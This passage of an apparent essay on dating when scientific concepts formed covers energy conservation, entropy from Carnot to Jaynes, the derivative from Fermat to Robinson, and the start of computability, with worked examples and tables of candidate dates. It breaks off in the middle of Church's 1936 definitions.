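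Katzir looks at people who used the idea before anyone had stated it properly. For example, Peter Mark Roget and later Faraday objected to Alessandro Volta's view that the mere contact of different metals produced the current in a battery. They argued that such a battery would create power out of nothing, since a current can do work and the contact uses nothing up, so chemical action in the battery had to supply the power. Neither needed a definition of energy to argue this. Katzir traces similar reasoning about light, electromagnetism, heat engines and animal heat from the late 1810s to the 1840s.

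### The four dates

| | Early end: Helmholtz, 1847 | Late end: Rankine, 1853 |
|---|---|---|
| Late start: Mayer, 1842 | 5 years | 11 years |
| Early start: Leibniz, 1686 | 161 years | 167 years |

In 1686 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that the force of a moving body depends on its mass times the square of its speed, which is twice what we now call its kinetic energy. He is a stronger candidate for the start of this concept than Descartes was for the reflex, because later writers on mechanics kept using and extending the quantity, and Helmholtz drew on their work. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange derived an equation in which a term for motion and a term for position add up to a constant, much as in Helmholtz's paper. *The Use of the Conservation of Living Force Before Helmholtz* argues against Caneva that French writers from Lagrange onwards used this sum, and that the principle was already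 linked to the impossibility of creating power out of nothing.

But Lagrange regarded the equation as a theorem about a limited class of mechanical systems. It did not account for what had become of the stone's 100 joules. *The Emergence of Energy Conservation* defends the contribution of mechanics, but still accepts that it is anachronistic to see the law as merely an extension of mechanics. Canguilhem would certainly reject Leibniz as a precursor, since Leibniz and the people who later stated the law were not asking the same question.

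Mayer has a better claim to the late start. In 1842 he asked how far a weight must fall to match the heating of an equal weight of water by one degree, and the finished concept answers such questions about the rate of exchange. Using Mohr's 1837 statement instead would extend the shortest duration from 5 years to 10, but Mohr did not ask how much of one force corresponds to how much of another. However, Mayer answered his question in the same paper. If Caneva is right that Mayer already had the concept, the time from question to answer was zero. The late start rule works less well in a case like this than when a problem stays open for years.

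Elkana's argument would rule out 1847 and move the early end to the 1850s. In 1853 the Scottish engineer William Rankine distinguished "actual" from "potential" energy. He applied the word "energy" to heat, light, electricity, chemical action and anything else that could be converted into these, without needing to assume that they could all be reduced to attracting particles. 1853 is the late end because this was a substantial change in scope.

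It is a rather early choice, however. Kipnis found that the terms "energy" and "energy conservation" were rare in about 200 papers and books from the three decades after Mayer and Joule, which discussed the mechanical equivalent of heat instead. The concept therefore came into general use under its present name after 1853, and perhaps after 1870. One could also argue for 1905, when Albert Einstein concluded that a body's mass is a measure of its energy, since this extended the concept to bodies at rest with no work stored in their position.

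In 1807 Thomas Young, an English physician and physicist, proposed "energy" as a new name for Leibniz's quantity, the product of mass and squared speed. Young did not extend the name to heat or to a raised weight, so 1807 belongs to the history of the word and is not one of the four dates for the concept.

The length of the interval depends far more on the choice of start than on the choice of end. Moving the start from Mayer in 1842 to Leibniz in 1686 adds 156 years, while moving the end from Helmholtz to Rankine adds 6. Even an end in 1905 would add only 58. Neither start is a very good measure of how long people worked on the problem. Most of the work after 1686 was on mechanics, and by 1842 physicists had spent more than twenty years reasoning about the impossibility of getting power from nothing. If we count from the arguments Katzir describes, the concept took about thirty years to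 reach Helmholtz's equation. That is probably the most realistic figure, though none of the four rules produces it.

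## Entropy, a definition reinterpreted after it was complete

Physicists use entropy to tell which changes can happen on their own. Conservation of energy would allow a cup of lukewarm tea to boil by taking heat from the cooler room, but this never happens because the total entropy of the tea and the room would fall. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius defined entropy in 1865, and students still learn his definition. The choice of end date matters far more for entropy than the choice of start date, the reverse of the case for energy, because physicists have since given entropy several other definitions. Under the most recent one, it measures missing information.

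### From Carnot's engine to Clausius's definition

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a perfect steam engine could get from a given amount of heat. He found that the limit depends only on the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser, whatever substance pushes the piston. Binney (2026), in *Entropy*, counts this as the first step towards the concept. But Carnot believed in caloric, so he assumed all the heat leaving the boiler arrives in the condenser.

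A modern example shows what he missed. Suppose the boiler is at 400 kelvin (degrees counted from absolute zero) and the condenser at 300. A perfect engine that takes 400 joules of heat from the boiler does 100 joules of work and passes the other 300 to the condenser. It gives out less heat than it takes in but the same amount of entropy, which is heat divided by temperature and here equals one joule per kelvin at both ends.

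Orphal mentions in *Rudolph Clausius (1822–1888) and His Concept of Mathematical Physics* that some people therefore credit Carnot with the second law of thermodynamics, the law that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. The philosopher Jos Uffink disagrees. In a passage that *Clausius’ Disgregation* quotes, he argues that thermodynamics began around 1850, when physicists tried to save Carnot's result without caloric. Even so, Carnot is a better precursor than Descartes was for the reflex, because Clausius knew that he was trying to save Carnot's theorem.

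*A History of Thermodynamics* (Saslow, 2020) describes how Clausius, in 1850, kept Carnot's limit, gave up the conservation of heat, and added the principle that heat cannot pass from a cold body to a hot one if nothing else changes. In the late 1840s, William Thomson had been stuck on the conflict between Carnot's theory and the equivalence of heat and work. He hesitated to accept the equivalence because he saw no evidence that heat could turn completely into work.

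In 1854 Clausius looked for a common measure of two changes in an engine, heat turning into work and heat passing from hot to cold. According to Thomas Aquinas College's *The Discovery of Entropy and its Significance* (2023), he reasoned that the "equivalence value" of turning work into heat must be proportional to the heat produced and could otherwise depend only on the temperature. After a very complicated argument he arrived at *Q*/*T*, the heat divided by the absolute temperature. He also showed that these values add up to zero over any reversible cycle, a series of changes that ends where it began and could also run backwards.

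It follows that when a body goes from one state to another, the values add up to the same total by every reversible route, just as the difference in height between two villages is the same by every path. The total therefore tells us something about the body's state. In 1865 Clausius, in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations*, gave this quantity the letter *S*, wrote

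d*S* = d*Q*/*T*

for a reversible change, and named it entropy after the Greek word for transformation.

Saslow thinks that Clausius had already established the quantity in 1854. That is nearly right, but Clausius was then assigning values to transformations, while students now learn that a body in a given state has an entropy. Truesdell, in a history of thermodynamics, attaches entropy to an earlier work, Rankine's first paper, which dates from about the same time as Clausius's 1850 paper. Saslow finds deep insights but shaky foundations in Rankine's work, and nobody teaches entropy from it today. Moulines (2012), in *Reconstrucción estructuralista de las teorías termodinámicas de Rudolf J. Clausius*, finds three distinct theories in the papers of 1850 and 1854 and concludes that thermodynamics "crystallized" gradually. This is a reason to treat 1865 as the end of a process, though today's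 definition did not appear in print until that year.

### Boltzmann and Gibbs

Clausius understood entropy as the sum of a term for a body's heat and the body's "disgregation", a measure he had introduced in 1862 of how widely its particles are dispersed. Disgregation is greater for steam than for water and greater for water than for ice. Physicists later dropped disgregation, though *Clausius’ Disgregation* quotes a historian who believes that Clausius thought it more fundamental than entropy.

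The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann replaced it with something countable. His friend Josef Loschmidt had objected in 1876 that the laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards, so they cannot by themselves explain why entropy only rises. Boltzmann answered in 1877 with an argument from probability. *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann’s Paper* (Sharp and Matschinsky, 2015) gives his example of seven molecules that share seven units of energy. There are 1,716 ways to distribute the units. One molecule has all the energy in only 7 of them. In 420 of them, three molecules have none, two have one unit each, one has two and one has three. If the molecules keep exchanging energy, they should be in the second condition far more often than in the first. With a realistic number of molecules, the most probable condition is so much more likely than the others that a gas will practically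 always move towards it and stay there.

Boltzmann showed that, for a gas in equilibrium, the logarithm of the number of arrangements matches Clausius's entropy, apart from a constant factor and an added constant. Physicists now write this as *S* = *k* log *W*, where *W* is the number of arrangements and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann’s Work in Statistical Physics* (2004) points out that Boltzmann never wrote the formula down himself, although it is on his tombstone.

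In 1902 the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs published a more general method. He imagined an endless collection of copies of a system, each in a different microscopic state, and described the collection by a probability density ρ. Its entropy is

*S* = −*k* ∫ ρ log ρ,

where the integral covers all possible states of the whole system. This works for liquids and solids too, because it can take account of forces between molecules. But entropy now belongs to the imaginary collection and no longer to the one flask on the bench.

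### Shannon and Jaynes

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a measure of how uncertain we are about the next message from a source. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, this measure, called entropy, is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, we can usually guess the result, and the entropy is only about 0.47 bits. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, note that the version of Shannon's formula for continuous quantities differs from Gibbs's only by the factor *k*.

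The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1957 that this was not a coincidence. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he showed that the entropies of Boltzmann, Gibbs and Shannon follow from the same logic. If we know the temperature of a gas but not what its molecules are doing, Jaynes's rule is to choose the probabilities that leave us as uncertain as possible given what we have measured, because choosing any others would assume knowledge we don't have. The rule yields the standard distributions of statistical mechanics. On this view, the entropy of the gas is the amount we don't know about its molecules. Binney even dates a clear understanding of entropy to Bell Labs in 1947, the year before Shannon's paper came out.

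### One gas, calculated in several ways

Suppose one mole of an ideal gas, about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules that do not attract or repel one another, slowly pushes out a piston until its volume doubles. A large water bath keeps the gas at 300 kelvin throughout.

To use Clausius's definition, we need the heat. The energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so it does not change here, and the gas must draw all the energy for its work from the bath. The work is *RT* ln 2, where *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. That comes to about 1,729 joules, and dividing by 300 kelvin gives

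Δ*S* = *R* ln 2 ≈ 5.76 joules per kelvin.

At 400 kelvin the gas would absorb a third more heat, but we would also divide by a temperature a third higher, so the answer would be the same.

We can apply Boltzmann's definition without considering heat. Each molecule now has twice as many possible positions. Two molecules have four times as many arrangements as before, three have eight times as many, and *N* molecules have 2ᴺ times as many. The temperature hasn't changed, so the range of speeds hasn't either. The entropy therefore rises by *k* ln 2ᴺ, or *Nk* ln 2. For one mole, *Nk* equals *R*, so the increase is again 5.76.

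The information view gives the same number. Before the expansion, we knew that every molecule was in the left half of the final volume. Afterwards, we would need the answer to one yes-or-no question per molecule to know which half it is in, so the missing information has grown by one bit per molecule. One bit equals *k* ln 2 in physical units, and 6.02 × 10²³ bits come to 5.76 joules per kelvin.

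If the gas instead starts behind a thin partition with a vacuum on the other side, and someone pulls the partition out, the gas rushes into the vacuum without absorbing any heat. Boltzmann discussed this case in 1877. Clausius's definition requires a reversible route, so we calculate the total entropy change using the slow piston, which gives 5.76. Boltzmann's count also gives the gas an entropy while it is still rushing in, when it has no single temperature or pressure and Clausius's definition does not apply.

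*Inferential vs. Dynamical Conceptions of Physics* (2013) explains that if we start with the probabilities for a gas in the left half of the vessel and follow them forward by the laws of mechanics, the entropy given by Gibbs's formula never changes. The increase is therefore zero. To get 5.76, we have to either replace those probabilities with new ones for a gas at rest in the whole vessel or deliberately blur them, as Gibbs suggested.

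### Whether a reinterpretation reopens the concept

An engineer in 1870 who knew Clausius's definition could have correctly calculated 5.76 without believing in molecules. That is the best reason to think that the later work only explained entropy. Frigg and Werndl stress that thermodynamic entropy is not a probabilistic notion and has nothing to do with disorder. *Routes towards an abstract thermodynamics in the late nineteenth century* (Bordoni 2013) describes a tradition, including Helmholtz and the younger Gibbs, that developed Clausius's theory without mechanical models. Even in 1902, according to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), Gibbs spoke only of "thermodynamic analogies" and never claimed to have reduced thermodynamics to mechanics. If the later work only explained entropy, then entropy is like oxygen, which remained the same gas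 when chemists gave up caloric.

Those who think the concept is still open can point to the rushing gas, where the numbers do not agree, and to the still heated argument over definitions. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* accepts that the Boltzmann and Gibbs entropies agree in equilibrium but calls it "clearly misguided" to identify Gibbs's with thermodynamic entropy. *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013) argues that Boltzmann's entropy conflicts with thermodynamics. (Its "Gibbs entropy" is a different quantity from the one above, a count of all the states up to a given energy.) The choice between that quantity and Boltzmann's entropy affects whether a system can have a temperature below absolute zero. Frigg and Werndl add that Boltzmann's entropy is proven to match Clausius's for ideal gases, but that it is an open question whether the match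 holds when the particles interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) reports that the field still has no generally accepted framework.

These disagreements are mostly about which microscopic quantity corresponds to thermodynamic entropy. To have that argument, the two sides must already agree fairly well on what thermodynamic entropy is. We also should not expect any microscopic quantity to match it perfectly. Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, warns against taking thermodynamic concepts too literally when looking for their basis in statistical mechanics.

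Another argument for reopening is that entropy has turned out to depend on the observer. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* says that a system's entropy depends on the variables one chooses to describe it. Suppose a partition separates half a mole of one variety of argon from half a mole of another, at the same temperature and pressure, and only some chemists can tell the two varieties apart. If we remove the partition, the chemists who can't tell them apart see no change, and for them the entropy stays the same. For the chemists who can, each variety has spread into twice its former volume, and the entropy has risen by 5.76 joules per kelvin.

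Clausius's own definition has the same consequence, though this would have surprised him. A chemist with a membrane that lets through only one of the varieties could mix them slowly, get work out of the process and measure the heat absorbed. That chemist would also find an entropy increase of 5.76, while a chemist without such a membrane would find no increase. Entropy therefore already depended on the observer in 1865, and the later definitions only made this easier to notice.

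It therefore seems best to say that a reinterpretation reopens a concept if it changes what the concept covers, and otherwise only explains it. (Nonstandard analysis later raised the same question about the derivative.) By this test Boltzmann reopened entropy, because he defined it for gases that are not in equilibrium. Jaynes is harder to classify, because he changed neither which gases have an entropy nor how much they have, but brought gases and messages under one idea. Some people now teach entropy that way from the start. *What Is Entropy?*, a short book based on a course taught in tweets, defines it as the information we don't know about a situation but could in principle learn. Others doubt that one idea covers both. *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* denies that either of the entropies it compares is a Shannon entropy, and attributes some bad arguments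 to that confusion.

### The dates for entropy

| | Early end: Clausius, 1865 | Late end: Boltzmann, 1877 | If Jaynes is the end, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late start: Clausius, 1850 | 15 years | 27 years | 107 years |
| Early start: Carnot, 1824 | 41 years | 53 years | 133 years |

The early end date is the firmest of these dates. Using the equivalence value of 1854 as the end instead would cut the shortest duration from 15 years to 4, a large proportional change but a difference of only 11 years. The late start could move back a year or two, to Thomson's difficulties with Carnot's theory.

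The late end date is 1877 only because the scope of the concept changed then. It would be a poor date for when the concept came into general use. Uffink notes that half a century after the second law appeared, there was so much confusion about it that the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to clarify it. One could also argue for 1902, 25 years later, since Boltzmann worked out his count for gases and only predicted that it would extend to liquids and solids.

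The figure of 133 years is the least convincing, because it counts from a question about steam engines to the answer to a different question. Carnot and Clausius wanted to know what limits an engine, and they didn't need a definition that also covers messages to answer that. If Jaynes completed a broader concept, its history should include the people who were trying to measure information, such as Ralph Hartley, who in 1928 proposed measuring it by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Counting from Hartley to Jaynes gives 29 years.

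## The derivative, used for two centuries before it was defined

The derivative of a quantity is the rate at which it is changing at a given moment. A car's speedometer, for example, shows the derivative of the distance the car has travelled. Clausius defined entropy before the long arguments over its meaning began, but mathematicians used the derivative long before they defined it. They were using it by the 1630s, and much of physics depended on it by the middle of the eighteenth century, but nobody had a definition fit for use in proofs until 1823. To date the concept, we have to decide whether the people who used it successfully before 1823 already had it.

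### Grabiner's four stages

In *The Changing Concept of Change* (1983), the historian Judith Grabiner divides the history of the derivative into four stages. Mathematicians first used it, then discovered it, then explored and developed it, and finally defined it.

| Stage | People | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Fermat, then Hudde and others | About 1630 to the 1660s |
| Discovered | Newton and Leibniz | Last third of the seventeenth century |
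| Explored and developed | Taylor, Maclaurin, Euler, Lagrange | 1715 to 1797 |
| Defined | Cauchy, Weierstrass | 1823 to 1872 |

In the first stage, people solved particular problems by methods that we now recognize as differentiation. By 1660 they had general rules for finding tangents to curves, and they knew that the tangent is level at a curve's highest point. Newton and Leibniz saw that all these rules relied on one concept, gave it a notation that made calculation almost automatic, and showed that finding a rate of change is the reverse of finding an area. According to Tou's *Math Origins*, Newton had written a full account by 1671, but it was not published until 1736. Leibniz published his in 1684.

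In the third stage the derivative became the main tool of mathematical physics. In 1739, for example, Leonhard Euler used it to work out how a spring vibrates. Lagrange gave the derivative its name and the notation *f*′(*x*) in 1797, and was the first to treat it as a function like any other.

### Fermat's largest product

Fermat illustrated his method with a problem whose answer was well known. He asked how to cut a line of length *b* into two parts so that their product is as large as possible. If one part is *x*, the product is *x*(*b* − *x*).

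Fermat had read in the Greek mathematician Pappus that a problem that generally has two solutions has only one at the maximum. For example, if we cut a line 10 units long into two pieces and multiply their lengths, we get 21 by cutting at 3 or 7, and 24 by cutting at 4 or 6, but we get the maximum, 25, only by cutting at 5.

Fermat therefore supposed that there was a second solution, *x* + *e*. Its product is

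(*x* + *e*)(*b* − *x* − *e*) = *bx* − *x*² + *be* − 2*xe* − *e*².

He treated this as if it were equal to the first product, *bx* − *x*². Cancelling what the two have in common leaves

*be* = 2*xe* + *e*².

He divided by *e* to get *b* = 2*x* + *e*. Then he dropped *e*, which gives *x* = *b*/2, so the cut goes in the middle of the line.

The answer is right, but Grabiner points out that Fermat never explained why he could divide by *e* and then get rid of it. He did not call *e* infinitely small or present the method as a case of anything more general. He later used the method for tangents without seeing how the two problems were connected.

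Historians still disagree about what *e* was. Sabetai Unguru reads the method as algebra about an equation with two unequal roots, so *e* is the gap between them and need not be small. With *x* = 4 and *e* = 2, the equation *b* = 2*x* + *e* holds exactly. Herbert Breger, whom *Fermat's dilemma* (2018) quotes and disputes, also denies that the method involves approximation. Katz, Schaps and Shnider (2012), in *Almost equal*, argue that Fermat had approximate equality in mind, at least in some problems, and draw on harder ones such as the refraction of light. The algebraic reading fits the divided line, because Fermat began with two solutions. It also makes him a weaker precursor of the derivative, since nothing in the example has to shrink.

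### Berkeley's objection

In 1734 the philosopher and bishop George Berkeley attacked Newton's calculus for relying on the same step that Fermat had left unexplained. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, illustrates his objection with the curve *y* = *x*². When *x* grows by *h*, *y* grows by 2*xh* + *h*². Dividing by *h* gives 2*x* + *h*, and dropping *h* then leaves 2*x*. Berkeley objected that we can't divide by *h* if it is zero, and can't drop it if it isn't.

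Fermat's example fails in the same way. If *e* is zero from the start, the equation he divides is just 0 = 0, which is true wherever we cut the line. If *e* is 2 and the line is 10 units long, the equation gives *x* = 4, where the product is 24 instead of the maximum, 25. Fermat needed *e* to be nonzero when he divided by it and zero afterwards. Berkeley called such quantities "ghosts of departed quantities", and said that people who reasoned like this had no right to call religion unreasonable.

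Newton had tried to address the problem in 1687 by describing the derivative as a limit, which a ratio approaches to within any given difference. But he added that the ratio can "never go beyond" its limit, which rules out any ratio that swings from one side of its limit to the other. He also left people arguing about whether a quantity ever reaches its limit.

Most mathematicians worried little about the foundations of calculus because their results were nearly always right. Grabiner thinks the results were right partly because the functions they met in physics were well behaved, and partly because mathematicians like Euler had good judgement. Apart from Colin Maclaurin, no leading mathematician spent much time on foundations in response to Berkeley's criticism.

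In 1784 the Berlin Academy offered a prize on the foundations of the calculus, with a question written by Lagrange. It asked how so many true theorems had come from "a contradictory supposition", and for a clear principle to replace the infinite. Dauben quotes the text in *Abraham Robinson and Nonstandard Analysis*. None of the entries satisfied Lagrange.

His own answer, in 1797, was to expand *f*(*x* + *h*) in powers of *h* and call the number in front of *h* the derivative. For the divided line this gives

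*f*(*x* + *h*) = *x*(*b* − *x*) + (*b* − 2*x*)*h* − *h*²,

so the derivative is *b* − 2*x*. He hasn't divided by *h* or dropped it, which is a neat way round Berkeley. Unfortunately, not every function with a derivative has such an expansion. Augustin-Louis Cauchy also found a function, e^(−1/*x*²), whose expansion at zero consists entirely of zeros although the function itself is not zero anywhere else.

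### What Cauchy and Weierstrass repaired

In 1823 Cauchy defined the derivative of *f* at *x* as the limit, if there is one, of

(*f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x*)) / *h*

as *h* goes to zero. For the divided line this ratio is *b* − 2*x* − *h*, as long as *h* is not zero. Suppose we want it to be within 0.01 of *b* − 2*x*. Any *h* closer to zero than 0.01 will do, apart from zero itself. The same argument works for a margin of 0.0001 or any other, so the limit is *b* − 2*x*. At the largest product the derivative is zero, and *x* = *b*/2 as before. Nobody has divided by zero or thrown *h* away, because *b* − 2*x* is the number that the ratios approach and we never claimed that it was one of them. This repairs the step that Berkeley attacked.

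Grabiner says that Newton, Maclaurin, d'Alembert and others had described the derivative in much the same way before Cauchy. Cauchy added a way to use that description in proofs. He took two very small numbers, δ and ε, and required the ratio to stay between *f*′(*x*) − ε and *f*′(*x*) + ε whenever *h* was smaller than δ. He also let variables pass their limits and ignored the old question of whether they reach them.

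The inequalities came from work on approximation. D'Alembert, for instance, had calculated how large the error could be after adding a given number of terms of a series. Cauchy instead asked how many terms one needs to make the error smaller than a given amount.

His proofs still had a gap. For each ε he chose one δ and assumed that it would work for every *x* in the interval. This is not always possible. The function *x*² sin(1/*x*), with the value 0 at *x* = 0, has a derivative everywhere, but it wiggles so fast near zero that no single δ will do. Karl Weierstrass, who taught in Berlin, distinguished carefully between the two cases and replaced Cauchy's words with inequalities throughout. In the form that students now learn, *L* is the derivative of *f* at *x* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

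|(*f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x*))/*h* − *L*| < ε whenever 0 < |*h*| < δ.

Here δ may be different for each *x*. Anyone who needs one δ for the whole interval must say so and prove that it exists.

Historians usually associate this style of definition with Weierstrass's 1861 lectures, which we know from a student's notes. Although he never published his lectures himself, Grabiner regards the modern definition as his and describes how his students carried it to other universities. In 1872 Weierstrass published a function that is continuous everywhere but has no derivative anywhere. Euler could not have asked whether such a function exists, because he had no exact test for whether a function has a derivative.

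### Archimedes as the earliest start

Some writers, including a few alignment researchers, credit Archimedes with an intuitive form of calculus in the third century BC. This would make the derivative's history about 2,000 years long.

Archimedes certainly had part of the concept. To find the area that a straight line cuts off from a parabola, he put the largest possible triangle inside it, then smaller triangles in the gaps, and so on. Each round adds a quarter of the area of the one before, so the total approaches 4/3 of the first triangle. He then proved that the area could be neither more nor less than this, because enough triangles would contradict any proposed difference. Cauchy's reasoning about margins is quite similar. Archimedes could also draw the tangent to a spiral.

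Archimedes needed a new argument for each curve, and he did not know that tangents and areas are connected. The Greeks thought of a tangent as a line that touches a curve without cutting it. Grabiner points out that this fails for *y* = *x*³, because the tangent at the origin crosses the curve. The Greeks studied few curves, so this rarely caused them trouble. Mathematicians got an unlimited supply of curves, and a reason to want one method for all of them, only after François Viète introduced symbolic algebra in 1591 and Descartes and Fermat began to describe curves by equations around 1630.

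His best results are about areas, which makes him a much better precursor of the integral than of the derivative. He would also fail Canguilhem's test for precursors, since he was not asking Fermat's question, so it seems best to leave him out here. A medieval scholar who argued that the area under a graph of velocity gives the distance travelled is a stronger candidate, because velocity is a rate of change. Clark University dates this argument to almost 300 years before most of calculus was developed. Grabiner accepts that medieval studies of motion prepared people for the idea, but she thinks the general concept came from geometry.

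### Robinson's infinitesimals and the argument over Cauchy

In 1961 the logician Abraham Robinson showed that a rigorous calculus could use infinitesimals after all. His nonstandard analysis adds positive numbers that are smaller than every positive ordinary number. If *e* is one of these, it is not zero, so we can divide by it, and for the divided line the ratio is *b* − 2*x* − *e*. We then round to the nearest ordinary number, *b* − 2*x*, which drops *e* without assuming that it is zero.

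By the test used for entropy, Robinson explained the derivative without reopening it, because the same functions have the same derivatives as before. Dauben reports that Robinson accepted that standard methods could also prove his results, though usually with more difficulty. Using 1961 as the end date would give a duration of 227 years from Berkeley or 324 from Fermat.

Robinson's work also led people to reread Cauchy. Borovik and Katz (2011), in *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?*, argue that the usual account, in which Cauchy began to replace infinitesimals with limits and Weierstrass finished the job, wrongly interprets Cauchy through Weierstrass's later work. They quote Cauchy's 1821 definition of a continuous function, in which an infinitely small change in *x* always produces an infinitely small change in *f*(*x*). They point out that Stephen Hawking quoted this definition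 on the same page where he wrote that Cauchy wanted to banish infinitesimals.

They do not claim that Cauchy had Robinson's theory, which depends on set theory that did not exist in the 1820s. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography* (2022), by Katz and others, claims only that Robinson's procedures match those of the older mathematicians better than Weierstrass's do. It even objects to calling those mathematicians "forerunners" of Robinson's theory.

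Many historians are unconvinced. In the 1980s Dauben criticized the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who had followed Robinson. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too. On the modern reading this is false, but Lakatos argued that it becomes true if the series also converges at points infinitely close to the ordinary ones. Dauben found no hint of such points in Cauchy. He also noted that Cauchy denied in 1833 that infinitely large numbers exist, and asked why Cauchy published an improved version of the theorem in 1853 if the first had been right. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) quotes Teun Koetsier, who thinks Cauchy would have told his readers if he had meant functions of infinitesimals.

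Other replies are about method. *Cauchy, infinitesimals and ghosts of departed quantifiers* (2017) quotes Craig Fraser's complaint that Robinson's followers approach history from "an essentially artificial point of view". Gert Schubring objects that they confuse text with context, according to *Controversies in the Foundations of Analysis* by Błaszczyk, Kanovei and colleagues. In *A Question of Fundamental Methodology* (2022), nine historians, including Archibald and Arthur, accused Katz's group of attacking isolated quotations taken out of context. The group answered that its critics disagree with each other about Cauchy, since Jesper Lützen accepts Grabiner's account of him and Schubring criticizes it. The number of papers is a poor guide to which side is winning, because the group alone has published over 80 articles in about 16 years, according to *Notes from the Underground*.

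Katz and his co-authors seem right that Cauchy never gave up infinitesimals, since his definitions use them. Dauben seems right that they were not Robinson's infinitesimals. Neither point changes the date much. *19th century real analysis, forward and backward* (2019) quotes Robinson's conclusion that Cauchy's "mental picture" of the derivative was significantly different from today's. This may well be true, but Cauchy published both the limit and the inequality with δ and ε in 1823.

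### Dating the derivative

| | Early end: Cauchy, 1823 | Late end: Weierstrass, 1861 |
|---|---|---|
| If the Berlin prize is the start, 1784 | 39 years | 77 years |
| Late start: Berkeley, 1734 | 89 years | 127 years |
| Early start: Fermat, 1637 | 186 years | 224 years |

The year 1637 is approximate. Grabiner dates Fermat's method to about 1630, while The Garden of Archimedes' *Fermat's rule for maxima and minima* gives January 1638 as the date of the letter in which he explained it to Marin Mersenne, who circulated new results among scholars. Using 1630 would add seven years to the bottom row.

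Berkeley fits the late start rule better than the Berlin Academy, because he asked exactly the question that Cauchy's definition answers, which is how we can divide by *h* and then discard it. He may not have been the first. Dauben mentions Bernard Nieuwentijt, who criticized Leibniz's infinitesimals in the 1690s. Dating the start to then would add about 40 years to the 89 years.

Neither of the two earlier candidates for the end date meets the early end rule, which requires a definition. Newton described a limit in 1687, 47 years before Berkeley's question, but calling his description a definition would be too generous. His variables could not cross their limits, and he did not turn the description into inequalities for use in proofs. Leibniz's working rules, published in 1684, are a better case for an early date because they were all that most users needed for the next century, but they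 did not settle what a derivative was.

The late end date of 1861 is defensible if it marks a change in scope. Cauchy's proofs applied only to functions where a single δ works for the whole interval, and Weierstrass's treatment covered the others. The date is too early to mark general use, because one course of lectures in Berlin did not change how the rest of Europe taught calculus. The function Weierstrass published in 1872 would be a safer marker and would move the end date 11 years later.

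The 39 years from the Berlin prize are probably the best estimate of how long mathematicians worked seriously on a definition. Simon L'Huilier and Lazare Carnot expanded their prize entries into books, published in 1787 and 1797. Grabiner also gives much of the credit to teaching. Eighteenth-century mathematicians had often lived at royal courts, but Lagrange and Cauchy lectured at the École Polytechnique in Paris, where they had to explain to students what a derivative was.

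## Computability, with an agreed end and a disputed beginning

A function is computable if a person could work out any of its values with only pencil and paper, by a mechanical method that requires no insight or ingenuity. We now call such a method an algorithm. Long division is one, and so is Euclid's procedure for finding the largest number that divides two others. As with the derivative, people used the idea long before anyone defined it. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that mathematicians had used particular algorithms for more than two thousand years, but that in 1931 nobody could say exactly which functions have one.

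In 1936 Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post published definitions of computability that turned out to agree, so the end of its formation can be dated more precisely than that of energy, entropy or the derivative. The start is much harder to date, because people had wanted a universal method since at least the seventeenth century without asking what a method is.

### Why a negative answer needs a definition

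In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published a logic textbook that described the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, as the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a procedure for deciding, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. First-order logic deals with "all" and "some" as well as "and", "or" and "not", so it can express a great deal of mathematics.

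Logicians already had procedures for simpler cases. If a formula contains only "and", "or", "not" and a few basic statements, we can try every combination of true and false. "A or not A" comes out true in both possible cases, so it is valid. We can accept this as a method without a general definition of "method", because anyone can follow it and see that it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* lists other parts of first-order logic for which Ackermann, Frank Ramsey, Kurt Gödel and others found procedures, also without a general definition.

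To show that no procedure exists, however, one has to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet. This can't be done while "procedure" means only whatever logicians would recognize as one. John von Neumann ran into this difficulty in a paper he completed by mid-1925 and published in 1927. He thought there was probably no general decision method, but admitted he had no idea how to prove it. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy also said he expected no such method, and he was glad because one would have put mathematicians out of work.

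Hilbert was confident that a method existed and would eventually be found. Someone with that confidence has good reason to look for a method but little reason to define what counts as one.

### The definitions of 1936

Church, who taught at Princeton, published first. His *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936) offered two definitions. One uses λ (lambda) formulas, in which the number 3 stands for applying a function three times, as in *f*(*f*(*f*(*x*))). To calculate, we substitute one formula into another until we can't simplify the result further.

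Church's other definition uses recursive functions, an idea he took from Gödel and Jacques Herbrand. A function is recursive if a finite set of equations fixes all its values by substitution. Two equations are enough for addition, if *S*(*x*) means the number after *x*:

*x* + 1 = *S*(*x*) and *x* + *S*(*y*) = *S*(*x* + *y*).

To add 2 and 2, we write the second 2 as *S*(1). Then 2 + *S*(1) = *S*(2 + 1) = *S*(3) = 4.

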